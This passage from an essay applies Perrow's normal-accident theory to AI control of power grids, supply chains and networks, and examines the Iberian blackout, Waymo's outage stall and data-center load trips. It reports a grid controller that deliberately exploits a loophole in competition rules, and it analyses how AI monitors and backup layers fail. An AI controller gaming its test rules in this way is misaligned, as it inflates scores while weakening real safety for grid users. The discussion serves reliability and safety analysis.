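Three other features make a grid more complex than a dam. Overloads can spread from line to line, with each failure making others more likely. All the generators in an interconnected grid share one frequency, so a disturbance in Atlanta can show up on instruments in Albany. Operators must also infer how safe the grid is, because no gauge shows whether it still meets the N-1 rule. The grid was therefore probably close to the middle line before anyone used AI to run it.

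### Learned controllers on simulated grids

Most of the evidence on AI control of grids comes from "Learning to Run a Power Network", a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE and its partners began in 2019. Each entrant's software runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps and tries to prevent a blackout over simulated days or weeks. The cheapest way to do this is to change the grid's layout. Inside a substation, each line, generator and customer connects to one of two metal bars, and moving a connection from one bar to the other reroutes the power.

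This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power plants to change their output is expensive. But there are many arrangements to choose from. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 65,000 for a single substation in the larger test grids. Human operators mostly rely on arrangements that have worked before.

Early results were mixed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) reported that even the best agents failed more than 30 percent of the competition's test scenarios. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) compared learned controllers with simpler ones on a small grid with 14 substations, both with and without an "opponent", a program that disconnects lines without warning. The table gives the average share of a run that each controller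 survived.

| Controller | No surprise outages | Surprise outages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 21% | 2% |
| Learned, trained without outages | 87% | 5% |
| Learned, trained with outages | 58% | 6% |
| One-step search, no learning | 100% | 9% |

The search simulated every allowed action and picked the one that minimized the load on the most heavily loaded line. It beat the learned controllers both with and without outages, but it needed about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 2 for the learned controllers. Training with outages helped the controller only slightly in runs with outages and made it much worse in runs without them. But every controller failed early in the runs with outages, so that small grid may have had too little spare capacity for any controller to keep it running.

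Larger grids are even harder to control. When Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning methods, the best survival rate fell from 0.99 on a grid with 14 substations to about 0.19 on one with 118.

More recent controllers look further ahead. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapted AlphaZero's method, which was developed for a program that taught itself chess and Go. When a line nears its limit, the controller simulates many sequences of actions and starts on the one that keeps the grid running longest. The best version kept the 14-substation grid running for 98 percent of the run. A version that searched without learned guidance did almost as well as the guided ones and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not enough by itself, and that a good grid controller may owe more of its skill to looking ahead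 and to rules drawn from physics than to what it has learned.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, November 2026) describes a grid controller with no learned rule. An optimizer and sensitivity formulas generate candidate actions, and the controller simulates the next ten minutes under each one before choosing. It completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios on a 118-substation grid with surprise outages, and almost every decision took less than a second. The team also tried learned components at three points in earlier versions and detected no benefit. One learned policy performed worse after training than before it.

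Competition winners had long combined learning with such checks. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, De Mol, Barbieri and colleagues (2025) observe that most successful entries intervene only in hazardous situations, and that many simulate an action before taking it. Simulating first makes a controller easier to inspect, because engineers can look at the predicted result of each action. But the prediction is only as good as the simulation, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues' simulations leave out unannounced outages.

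### How the controllers fail

Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller failed 58 times in 764 practice runs. In seven of these failures, the generators could not make the adjustments the grid needed because they had too little room to reduce their output. The median room was 79 megawatts, compared with 151 in completed runs. The lines were no more heavily loaded than in completed runs, so an operator watching line loads would have had no warning. Seven cases are few, but they illustrate how a grid can lose slack without its operators noticing.

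The researchers also trained models to predict which actions would leave the grid able to survive a fault 40 to 200 steps (roughly 3 to 17 hours) later. The models scored between 0.57 and 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This fits Perrow's claim that people cannot foresee dangerous combinations, although better models might find patterns these missed.

Parts of the controller also behaved differently together than alone. One optimizer, running by itself, completed 70 of the 764 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed with no control. But in the full controller, a simulation screened the optimizer's proposals first, and when the researchers removed the optimizer, completions fell from 706 to 631. Engineers who tested the optimizer alone would have rejected a useful part, while those who tested only the full controller would not have learned how badly the optimizer performed without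 the screen.

Two other findings show how success in a simulator can mislead:

- **A loophole.** Under the competition's rules, the opponent cancels an attack on a region if one of that region's attackable lines is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each of three regions. This cut the number of attacks across the practice runs from 2,378 to 62. The team designed the trick deliberately and warned that a different attacker could exploit the lost redundancy. Storms don't follow the competition's rules either.
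- **An outdated map.** The controller uses estimates of how a change on one line affects the others, and these should change with the grid's layout. On the competition's platform they stayed fixed at the original layout, because the code read them from a copy of the grid that the platform never updated. The controller still completed most scenarios, so the score alone would not have revealed the fault.

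### Which way the grid moves

AI could loosen the grid's coupling by finding substitutes, such as a new route for power around an overloaded line, which would give operators more time. In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, a review by the competition's organizers, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) argued that the agents could expand knowledge of the grid's flexibility beyond human capability. In Zetto and colleagues' simulations, the grid lasted about three days on average with no action and almost the full four weeks with the best controller.

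But the extra time depends on the controller continuing to work, and the controller may leave the grid in an unfamiliar layout. In van der Sar and colleagues' runs without outages, the learned controller and the search each had up to five of the 14 substations away from their standard layout at once. Operators who took over then would have to understand an arrangement they might never have used. Marot and colleagues favored assistants for operators over a fully autonomous system. With an assistant, operators would at least see each change as they approved it.

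I would therefore place a grid with closed-loop AI control of its layout just inside the complex half of the chart, still on the tightly coupled side. Better forecasts alone don't move a grid that far, because they reduce surprises without adding new ways for equipment to interact, as long as operators keep the reserves that covered the old forecasting errors.

### AI needs the grid too

AI also creates a loop between the grid and the computers that help run it. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on data centers, power, water and telecommunications. A power problem could therefore disable the software meant to correct it. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) describes a voltage spike that corrupts a device in a substation, causing an AI controller to miss signs of instability. In another example, frequency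 swings cause controllers to malfunction and delay their corrections. These examples are illustrations rather than documented incidents, but both describe the kind of feedback loop that Perrow worried about.

Batteries and backup generators break this loop for as long as they last. The location of the software also matters, because a small controller in a substation needs little power and no distant connection, while a large model in a remote data center needs a lot of power and a long-distance connection. The worst arrangement would be a utility's controller running in a data center whose power that controller could cut.

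Data centers also affect the grid as customers. Suppose ten of them, using 150 megawatts each, switch to their own batteries when the voltage dips. This protects their computers but suddenly leaves the grid with 1,500 megawatts too much generation. Under the governor formula from the first section, if 60,000 megawatts of generators respond, the frequency would settle about 0.075 hertz too high, which is manageable. If only 6,000 megawatts respond, the rise would be 0.75 hertz, which could trip protective equipment. The data centers could cause a second disturbance by reconnecting at the same time.

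The same ten data centers could make the grid safer if they reduced their demand gradually on request. When a grid is short of power, cutting demand by 1,500 megawatts helps about as much as adding 1,500 megawatts of generation. Large AI customers can therefore tighten or loosen the coupling, depending on how they respond to trouble and whether they all do so in the same second.

Infrastructures depended on one another before AI. IRGC's *Managing and Reducing Social Vulnerabilities from Coupled Critical Infrastructures* (2018) treats electricity, gas, water, rail, and information and communication services as one highly complex "system of systems". AI adds another connection, which can act in both directions within seconds.

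### Supply chains

Unlike a grid, a typical supply chain is loosely coupled. Warehouses hold stock, buyers can often find another supplier or carrier, and most goods can wait. Exceptions include chains that carry fresh food or supply factories with parts an hour before they are needed.

Logistics is also complex. Firms that seem independent may rely on the same port, the same software or the same supplier two steps back. Their information is indirect, because each firm sees its own customers' orders rather than what the final customers want. Perrow counted the ability to delay a process as slack, but late deliveries also delay feedback, so a manager may respond to a shortage with several extra orders before the first one arrives.

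The Beer Game, a classroom exercise, isolates this problem. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each orders from the next up the chain. As *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) explains, players cannot see final demand or their partners' stock. Small changes in what customers buy turn into large swings in orders to the factory, a pattern researchers call the bullwhip effect.

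A shop that sells 100 cases a week shows how it starts. Deliveries take three weeks, and one unusual sale leaves the shop 20 cases short. A manager who counts the goods already on order buys 20 extra cases once. A manager who looks only at the shelf follows this rule:

order = 100 + (target stock − stock on the shelf)

The shelf is still 20 cases short the next week and the week after, so this manager orders the missing cases three times.

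| Week | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order, counting goods on the way | 120 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Order, looking only at the shelf | 120 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 120 | 180 |

Demand was back at 100 throughout the swings, which came entirely from the ordering rule and the delay. The wholesaler, who sees only the orders, may think that customer demand is erratic.

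*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which language models placed the orders. Like human players, the models failed to count all the goods on the way, which contributed to the bullwhip effect. Negotiation between agents reduced the effect. In another experiment, orders varied widely between runs of the same game, so the researchers added guardrails, such as budget caps, to prevent panic buying.

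That variation makes single trials nearly worthless. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a separate agent ran each company in a disrupted supply chain. Repeated runs differed enough to reverse conclusions about which model did better, and technical failures in the test setup silently changed the results. One good season with an ordering agent would therefore give a company little evidence of how the agent would perform in the next season.

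Automation need not amplify the swings. A one-line formula that counts the goods already on the way avoids the error in the table, and software can apply it without a human's impatience. If firms also share their sales data, the factory can respond to customers' demand instead of guessing at it from the wholesaler's orders.

Better forecasting is a less certain remedy. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues showing that exponential smoothing, a forecasting method that gives recent data the most weight, can itself amplify the swings. A good forecast also tempts a company to hold less stock. A standard formula for the reserve is:

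reserve stock = safety factor × daily forecast error × √(delivery time in days)

Halving the forecast error halves the reserve stock a company needs for ordinary variation in demand. But if a port closes, that smaller reserve lasts only half as long. The better forecast loosens the coupling only if the company keeps some of the stock it no longer seems to need.

Supply chains with AI ordering therefore belong in the complex, loosely coupled quadrant, along with universities. They usually fail through a shortage or glut that people have weeks to notice. The worrying supply chains carry medicine or food and already no longer hold reserve stock.

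### Communication networks

Communication networks are harder to place because their coupling depends on what fails. Routers hold data for only a fraction of a second, so timing is tight. But a lost packet does little harm because the sender can transmit it again. Large networks also usually have several routes between two points, so a cut cable is a minor event in a well-built network.

The control software is much more tightly coupled. Thousands of routers may take their settings from one program, and a bad setting can reach all of them before anyone notices. Spare cables don't help if every router has the same wrong settings. Separate companies may also run cables through the same trench or depend on the same internet address lookup service. Information is also indirect, since a sending computer often infers congestion on a route from missing packets alone.

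Automated traffic control adds feedback between programs with the same objective. Suppose 12 controllers each send 10 units of traffic over one of two links, each with a capacity of 100 units. Seven use link A and five use link B. All 12 receive the same reading, and the seven on link A switch to link B because it is less busy. Link B then receives 120 units, which exceeds its capacity.

| | Link A | Link B |
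| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 70 | 50 |
| After the first reading | 0 | 120 |
| After the second reading | 120 | 0 |

Neither link was overloaded at the start, but now one of them always is. If each controller on the busier link instead moved with a probability of one in seven, one would move on average, and the traffic would settle near 60 units on each link. As with the two controllers that corrected the same error, the fix is simple for an engineer who knows about the other controllers. Engineers are less likely to know about them when a telephone company, a cloud provider and a video service each steer their own traffic.

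AI could help most by isolating faults faster. Software that recognizes a failing router within seconds can send traffic around it and stop the trouble from spreading. Perrow favored modular systems because they make "complexity less interactive and coupling less tight", and quick isolation has a similar effect on a network not built in modules. This works well for broken equipment, but when the fault is in the controller, the same speed spreads the damage, and engineers may be able to reach the controller only through the network it has just disabled.

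The evidence here is mostly reasoning. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, describes how failures could spread through shared models, data flows and optimization loops. It warns that models of purely physical dependencies between infrastructures may not show these paths, and that a compromised AI supplier could create a common-mode failure across otherwise independent organizations. But the review does not measure how often automated traffic control causes or prevents outages.

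I would put networks in the complex half, loosely coupled for equipment faults and tightly coupled for faults in shared control software. AI probably sharpens that contrast. The table below gives the likely changes if AI acts in closed loop. AI that only forecasts or advises should have smaller effects.

| Infrastructure | Axis | Likely change with AI | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
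| Power grids | Complexity | Increases, through unfamiliar layouts and interacting software | Moderate in simulation, none from live grids |
| Power grids | Coupling | Loosens while the controller works and reserves remain; tightens if the controller and grid depend on each other | Moderate in simulation for the first part, reasoning for the second |
| Logistics | Complexity | Increases if each firm's agent acts alone; may decrease if firms share data | Weak: small simulated games with unstable results |
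| Logistics | Coupling | Tightens if better forecasts lead firms to cut stock; otherwise little change | Weak: simple arithmetic, no field trials |
| Networks | Complexity | Increases where several optimizers steer the same traffic | Very weak: reasoning and worked examples |
| Networks | Coupling | Loosens for equipment faults, tightens for faults in shared control software | Very weak: reasoning only |

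## Recent failures tested against Perrow's definition

Simulated grids can show how a controller might fail, but they leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. Perrow's definition can be tested against three recent cases involving real equipment: the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, the stalling of Waymo's driverless taxis during a San Francisco power cut that December, and several incidents since 2024 in which American data centers abruptly switched to backup power.

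Whether a failure fits Perrow's definition depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, so each system here includes everyone whose equipment was involved. In Spain that means the power companies as well as the grid operator, in San Francisco Waymo's remote staff as well as its cars, and in the United States incidents the data centers as well as the grid.

| Question | Iberian blackout | Waymo stall | Data-center transfers |
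| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did several failures interact? | Yes | Partly, but most of the trouble had one cause | Yes, although the devices worked as set |
| Had designers anticipated it? | Not this combination | A dark traffic signal, yes; a whole district of them, apparently not | Not in 2024, but largely by 2026 |
| Could operators understand it in time? | No | Yes, but not soon enough to prevent jams | Not in time to prevent it, but in time to correct the effects |
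| Was there slack? | Yes, but it took too long to use | Too little remote help | Yes, enough to absorb the shock |
| Had someone ignored a warning? | Yes, but most warnings were vague | Unclear | By 2026, people had acted on warnings too slowly |
| Did a learned component matter? | No | Only indirectly | No |
| Best description | System accident | Ordinary automation with too little capacity | Partly fits in 2024; slow management by 2026 |

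### Ninety seconds in Spain

The blackout left more than 50 million people without power, some for 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts from European grid companies and regulators spent ten months investigating it. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

The voltage on a transmission line rises when the line carries little power or when the grid has too little equipment to absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Power plants can absorb reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators switch on when the voltage climbs.

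In the half hour before the collapse, the grid oscillated twice, with power swinging back and forth between regions. Operators in Spain and France reduced Spain's exports and reconnected some lines. This stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. The oscillations had also caused moments of low voltage, when operators had to disconnect some of the reactors, and those reactors were still disconnected when the voltage began to climb.

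Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the panel's 472-page report, gives the sequence that followed.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises at many points as large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts |
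| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The 355 megawatts lost near Granada should have been survivable. A large nuclear reactor produces about three times as much, and the N-1 rule requires a grid to withstand losing one. The loss was dangerous because of how Spain's wind and solar plants handled reactive power. Many followed a fixed rule:

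reactive power absorbed = fixed ratio × power produced

This rule does not depend on voltage. With a ratio of 0.2, a plant that cuts its output from 500 megawatts to 250 also cuts its absorption from 100 units to 50, even if the voltage is already too high. A plant that disconnects absorbs nothing, so each disconnection raised the voltage, which disconnected more plants.

Several other weaknesses made this loop stronger. Some conventional power plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spain at times let its 400-kilovolt lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, but plants were only required to stay connected up to 435 or 440, so there was almost no margin. Some plants' protective equipment was set to disconnect them below even those limits. Rooftop solar panels, which grid operators could neither monitor nor control, were also switching off. The expert panel concluded that no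 single factor would have caused the blackout on its own.

The grid did have slack, since about 42 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was unused at 12:32. But operators had to decide on each connection and make it manually, and they had 79 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of synchronism. Perrow's list of features of tight coupling doesn't distinguish a missing reserve from one that is too slow, but the difference affects the remedy. Spain could gain a lot of usable slack by automating reactors it already owns, as the panel recommended.

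The automatic defenses worked as designed and still failed. They disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The engineers who designed these defenses, like the operators at Three Mile Island, relied on a rule that made sense for a different emergency.

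In those 79 seconds, no one could have worked out what was happening, either. Even when the panel published its first report in October 2025, it still lacked some of the data it had requested from Spanish companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

### Did the warnings predict it?

The argument against calling this a system accident is that people knew of the risk beforehand. A Spanish Senate inquiry concluded in April 2026 that the blackout was foreseeable, and one of its senators called it "the result of a known vulnerability". The inquiry mainly blamed the energy ministry and Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid. Pinedo and Lombardi (2026), who reported the findings for Reuters, note that the opposition controls the Senate.

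Recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica and the power companies support part of this. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) quotes a call from January 31, 2025, about a sudden drop in voltage, but the blackout came from a rise in voltage. On April 7, staff worried about a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, but the panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe. Acting on that warning alone could have been expensive without preventing the blackout.

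Other callers came closer to predicting the cascade, though they did not describe how it would unfold. The Portugal News (2026) reports that companies complained of fluctuations on April 16 and 26, and that callers warned of possible automatic disconnections. These warnings gave Red Eléctrica good reason to keep more reactive power in reserve, and the panel found that a larger reserve could have prevented the cascade.

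The companies involved prefer simpler explanations. The heads of the utilities Endesa and Iberdrola told the Senate that Red Eléctrica was solely responsible for the blackout, and Iberdrola's chief blamed a single planning error in voltage control, according to Ara's *Endesa and Iberdrola again point the finger at Red Eléctrica* (2026). Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed power plants that disconnected wrongly or broke voltage-control rules, and said it had planned the day assuming that every plant would comply. Both sides have a financial interest in who is blamed. Spain's energy regulator opened proceedings against several companies in April 2026, and by December 3 it had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Its three most serious cases include one against Red Eléctrica's parent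 company and one against Iberdrola.

A planning error may well have been necessary for the blackout without being its only cause, since plants that adjusted to the voltage, or protection that was set correctly, might have stopped the same cascade. The blackout meets the definition in Perrow's book because several failures combined in a way that designers had not provided for and operators could not understand in time. It would fail his stricter 2012 test, which requires that everyone tried very hard to be safe.

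It gives much less support to his claim that such accidents are inevitable. The panel's remedies all use existing technology. The panel also found the causes similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe, and it amended two recommendations from that investigation to cover fast rises in voltage. Europe's grid operators had therefore been learning from accidents, but had not yet applied those lessons to accidents involving such rises.

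### Driverless cars in the dark

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit San Francisco, at one point affecting 130,000 customers. Traffic signals went dark, and some Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes asks a person at a remote center to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

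A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive two. If a power cut raises the number to 12, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 12 minutes. Every stopped car also blocks the traffic behind it, which may include other cars that then need help.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, observed that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Staff may then have to move certain cars first, which is hard if the remote-help system treats each car separately. The stall also illustrates Critch and Krueger's point about mass handovers, since stopping to ask for help is cautious for one car but can jam a city when hundreds do it at once.

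The stall nevertheless fits Perrow's definition poorly. One power cut caused both the dark signals and the surge in requests, so this was mainly a common-mode failure followed by a queue. A planner considering a district-wide power cut could have predicted the queue with the arithmetic above. The staff also understood the problem well enough to act. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

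Waymo's cars use machine learning to drive, and their uncertainty about dark intersections contributed to the requests for human help. But cars with hand-written rules for when to ask would have formed the same queue if they had asked as often, because the bottleneck was the number of people available to answer. City officials sharply criticized the stalled vehicles, according to the local news site Hoodline (2025), while Waymo stressed how unusual the event was. The size of the power cut excuses some delay, but cities lose power often enough that an operator of driverless cars should test for it.

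Waymo has since begun updating the whole fleet to give its cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce the number of requests, but a mistake in the update would also reach every car.

### Data centers that leave together

On the evening of July 10, 2024, data centers in one area of the eastern United States switched to backup power together when the voltage dipped. Their demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts in less than a minute and a half.

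According to the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, a part failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. The line's protection correctly disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it because most short circuits, such as those from lightning, clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so the attempts caused further dips in voltage. There were three attempts at each end of the line, and the first attempts at the two ends were simultaneous. Together with the original fault, they produced six dips in 82 seconds.

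Many of the data centers had a control that switched the site to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid at once and stayed off for hours.

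Both the reconnection scheme and the counters did what their owners set them to do, and neither is dangerous alone. They interacted because nobody had compared their settings. The mismatch was slight. By NERC's times, no 60-second period contained more than four of the six dips, so a counter set to five would never have triggered, though that setting would work only if the data center's equipment could tolerate the extra dips.

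The event is a real example of two control systems causing trouble with nothing broken. Neither the grid's operators nor its planners had anticipated it, since planners normally prepared for a sudden loss of generation rather than demand. But the consequences were mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. The event therefore fits the first half of Perrow's definition, a hidden interaction, but the grid had enough slack to prevent an accident.

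### The same surprise, but larger

A similar event followed in February 2025. Then, on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service, this time in Northern Virginia. According to PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid too. The two groups had been using a combined 4,069 megawatts, but PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 megawatts, or just under 4 percent.

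The second wave involved the same kind of loop as the Iberian blackout, except that demand disconnected instead of generation. The disturbance in Virginia may have died out because the second loss was only about a third of the first, whereas the losses in Spain grew from 355 megawatts to 727 and then 928. PJM's operators cut generation and returned the grid to its required balance in nine minutes, within the 30 minutes that NERC allows.

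PJM's grid was large enough to absorb this loss, but the next one may be bigger. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. The events also happen too fast for people to prevent. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns of reductions and oscillations that leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

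Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centers at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. He writes that companies copied the same designs from site to site, and "correlated design produced correlated tripping". Shared designs explain the scale of the events better than complexity does. If the sites' settings had varied widely, some would have disconnected at the first dip and others at the fifth or not at all.

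The general problem was foreseeable by July 2026, because NERC had warned in a review published 18 months earlier that a sudden loss of demand raises the voltage. The second wave may have been new, but the first was a larger version of a known event. Slow management explains the first wave better than Perrow's theory does, although the delay is partly a result of how the industry works. Data-center owners controlled the settings, NERC's standards did not apply to them, and they lost very little by switching to batteries too often.

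### Rules for staying connected

NERC at first only recommended practices for large customers, in a September 2025 alert, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The analysis also notes that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, which required grid companies to take seven actions. On July 16, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first of them by the end of the year.

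The drafts that NERC (2026) put out for comment in August cover studies and data before a site connects, communication with grid operators, and the coordination of protective settings. The last directly addresses the cause of the 2024 event. The standards passed an industry vote in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

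The first set of NERC standards will not specify which dips data centers must tolerate. PJM expects NERC to add these ride-through rules in 2027 and has proposed its own in the meantime. Under the plan PJM (2026) filed on November 16, new sites of 50 megawatts or more would have to meet the requirements before connecting, starting on January 16, 2027. Existing sites would generally get a year to comply. PJM says its rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them. Texas already has ride-through rules, which took effect in August 2026.

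Ride-through rules loosen the coupling, because a site that tolerates a brief dip gives the grid time to recover. But Savalia acknowledges that some existing equipment can't meet such rules and that changing a design can take years.

The threshold is the weak point because it applies to each site separately, while the danger comes from many sites acting together. Forty sites of 40 megawatts each would all fall below a 50-megawatt threshold. If they shared a design, they could drop 1,600 megawatts at once, more than in 2024. Spain's rooftop solar panels caused a similar problem with much smaller units. Regulators could keep the threshold and still reduce this risk by asking equipment makers how many sites use each setting.

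### No learned controller at fault

None of these failures started with a learned controller. The European panel traced the failure in Spain to fixed rules, wrong settings, weak oversight and manually operated switches. American data centers run a great deal of AI, but the devices that disconnected them follow simple thresholds and counters. AI contributed to those events by increasing the demand for electricity in one place.

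This is only weak evidence that learned controllers are safe. Few learned controllers seem to operate infrastructure without a person's approval, so they have had few opportunities to cause an accident, and three cases can't rule out a failure elsewhere. Investigators could also miss a controller's role in a failure. The Iberian panel struggled to get records from ordinary power plants, and New York's regulator did not know how much AI its own utilities used. To identify a learned controller as a cause, investigators would need to know that it was there, which version was running, and what inputs it received and what commands it sent in the seconds before the failure.

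## Backup layers that cause accidents

Owners who let a learned controller act directly on equipment will want a backup in case it goes wrong, such as a monitor that blocks dangerous commands or a second controller that takes over. Engineers call this redundancy, and it is their standard way of building a reliable system from unreliable parts. Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree about how much it helps.

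### The arithmetic of two layers

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting whatever result most of them gave, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) explains why regulators came to depend on this idea. US rules allow a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. A single test rig would take about 114,000 years to run that long, but an engineer can calculate the combined failure rate of two layers in a minute by multiplying their individual rates.

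If each of two layers fails 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

Both layers now fail together 1 time in 925, roughly eleven times as often as before. A third layer with the same weakness improves this only to about 1 in 1,000, because the shared cause disables that layer too. Removing the shared cause would reduce failures far more than adding another layer.

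In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean when volcanic ash clogged them. The engines restarted only after the aircraft glided out of the ash cloud. According to Downer, the industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

### How backups backfire

Sagan's study of nuclear close calls had inclined him toward Perrow's view. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes three ways that redundancy can backfire. It is about the extra guards posted at American nuclear sites after September 11, 2001, but the argument also applies to machines.

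Extra layers can fail for the same reason as the old ones, or introduce a new cause of failure. For example, a new guard may be working for the attackers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent. With four, there is almost no chance of losing all the engines, but there are more engines that can explode, so the total rises to 3.9 percent. A backup AI controller has both problems. It may misread a storm just as the main controller does, and if it starts up while the main controller is still running, the two may correct the same error twice.

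People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman only suspects that the number of reviewers contributed, but adding reviewers can increase the number of missed errors if each one relaxes enough. One careful checker who catches 90 percent of errors misses 10 percent, while two who each catch only 65 percent together miss about 12 percent. On a power grid, an operator may approve commands without reading them because an AI monitor has passed them, while the monitor's developers count on the operator to catch what it misses.

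Finally, operators may use the added safety to run the system harder. Suppose an AI monitor stops nine out of ten dangerous overloads, but the utility then runs its lines so close to their limits that overloads become ten times as common. The risk would be the same as before the utility installed the monitor, and ten times as high whenever the monitor is out of service.

These effects are not equally harmful. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force in *How a System Backfires* and found that only the first effect, modeled as infiltrators among the guards, made security worse by itself. Shirking wasted guards and made the infiltration worse, while overcompensation left the system close to the point where infiltration could overwhelm it. The model's numbers are assumptions, so it can't establish how strong each effect is in a real plant. But its remedy of increasing the capacity to supervise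 backups as their number grows is plausible for AI too.

### False interventions

A backup can also cause an accident when nothing else is wrong. A monitor that checks a grid every five minutes makes 105,120 checks a year. If it intervenes wrongly in 1 check in 10,000, it will do so about ten times a year, probably far more often than a real emergency occurs. Each mistaken intervention disconnects healthy equipment or changes a setting that was correct.

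Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it will miss more real emergencies. If they leave it as it is, the staff may switch it off. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat safety measures that get in the way of the job, for instance by propping open locked doors.

The device that selects which layer to use can also make mistakes. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upward after an accelerometer failed. The accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed unit would put out zero volts, Downer explains. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer mishandled. Engineers can't solve this by duplicating the selecting device, because something would then have to choose between the duplicates.

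### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so since the late 1970s some engineers have proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The method achieves its calculated reliability only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

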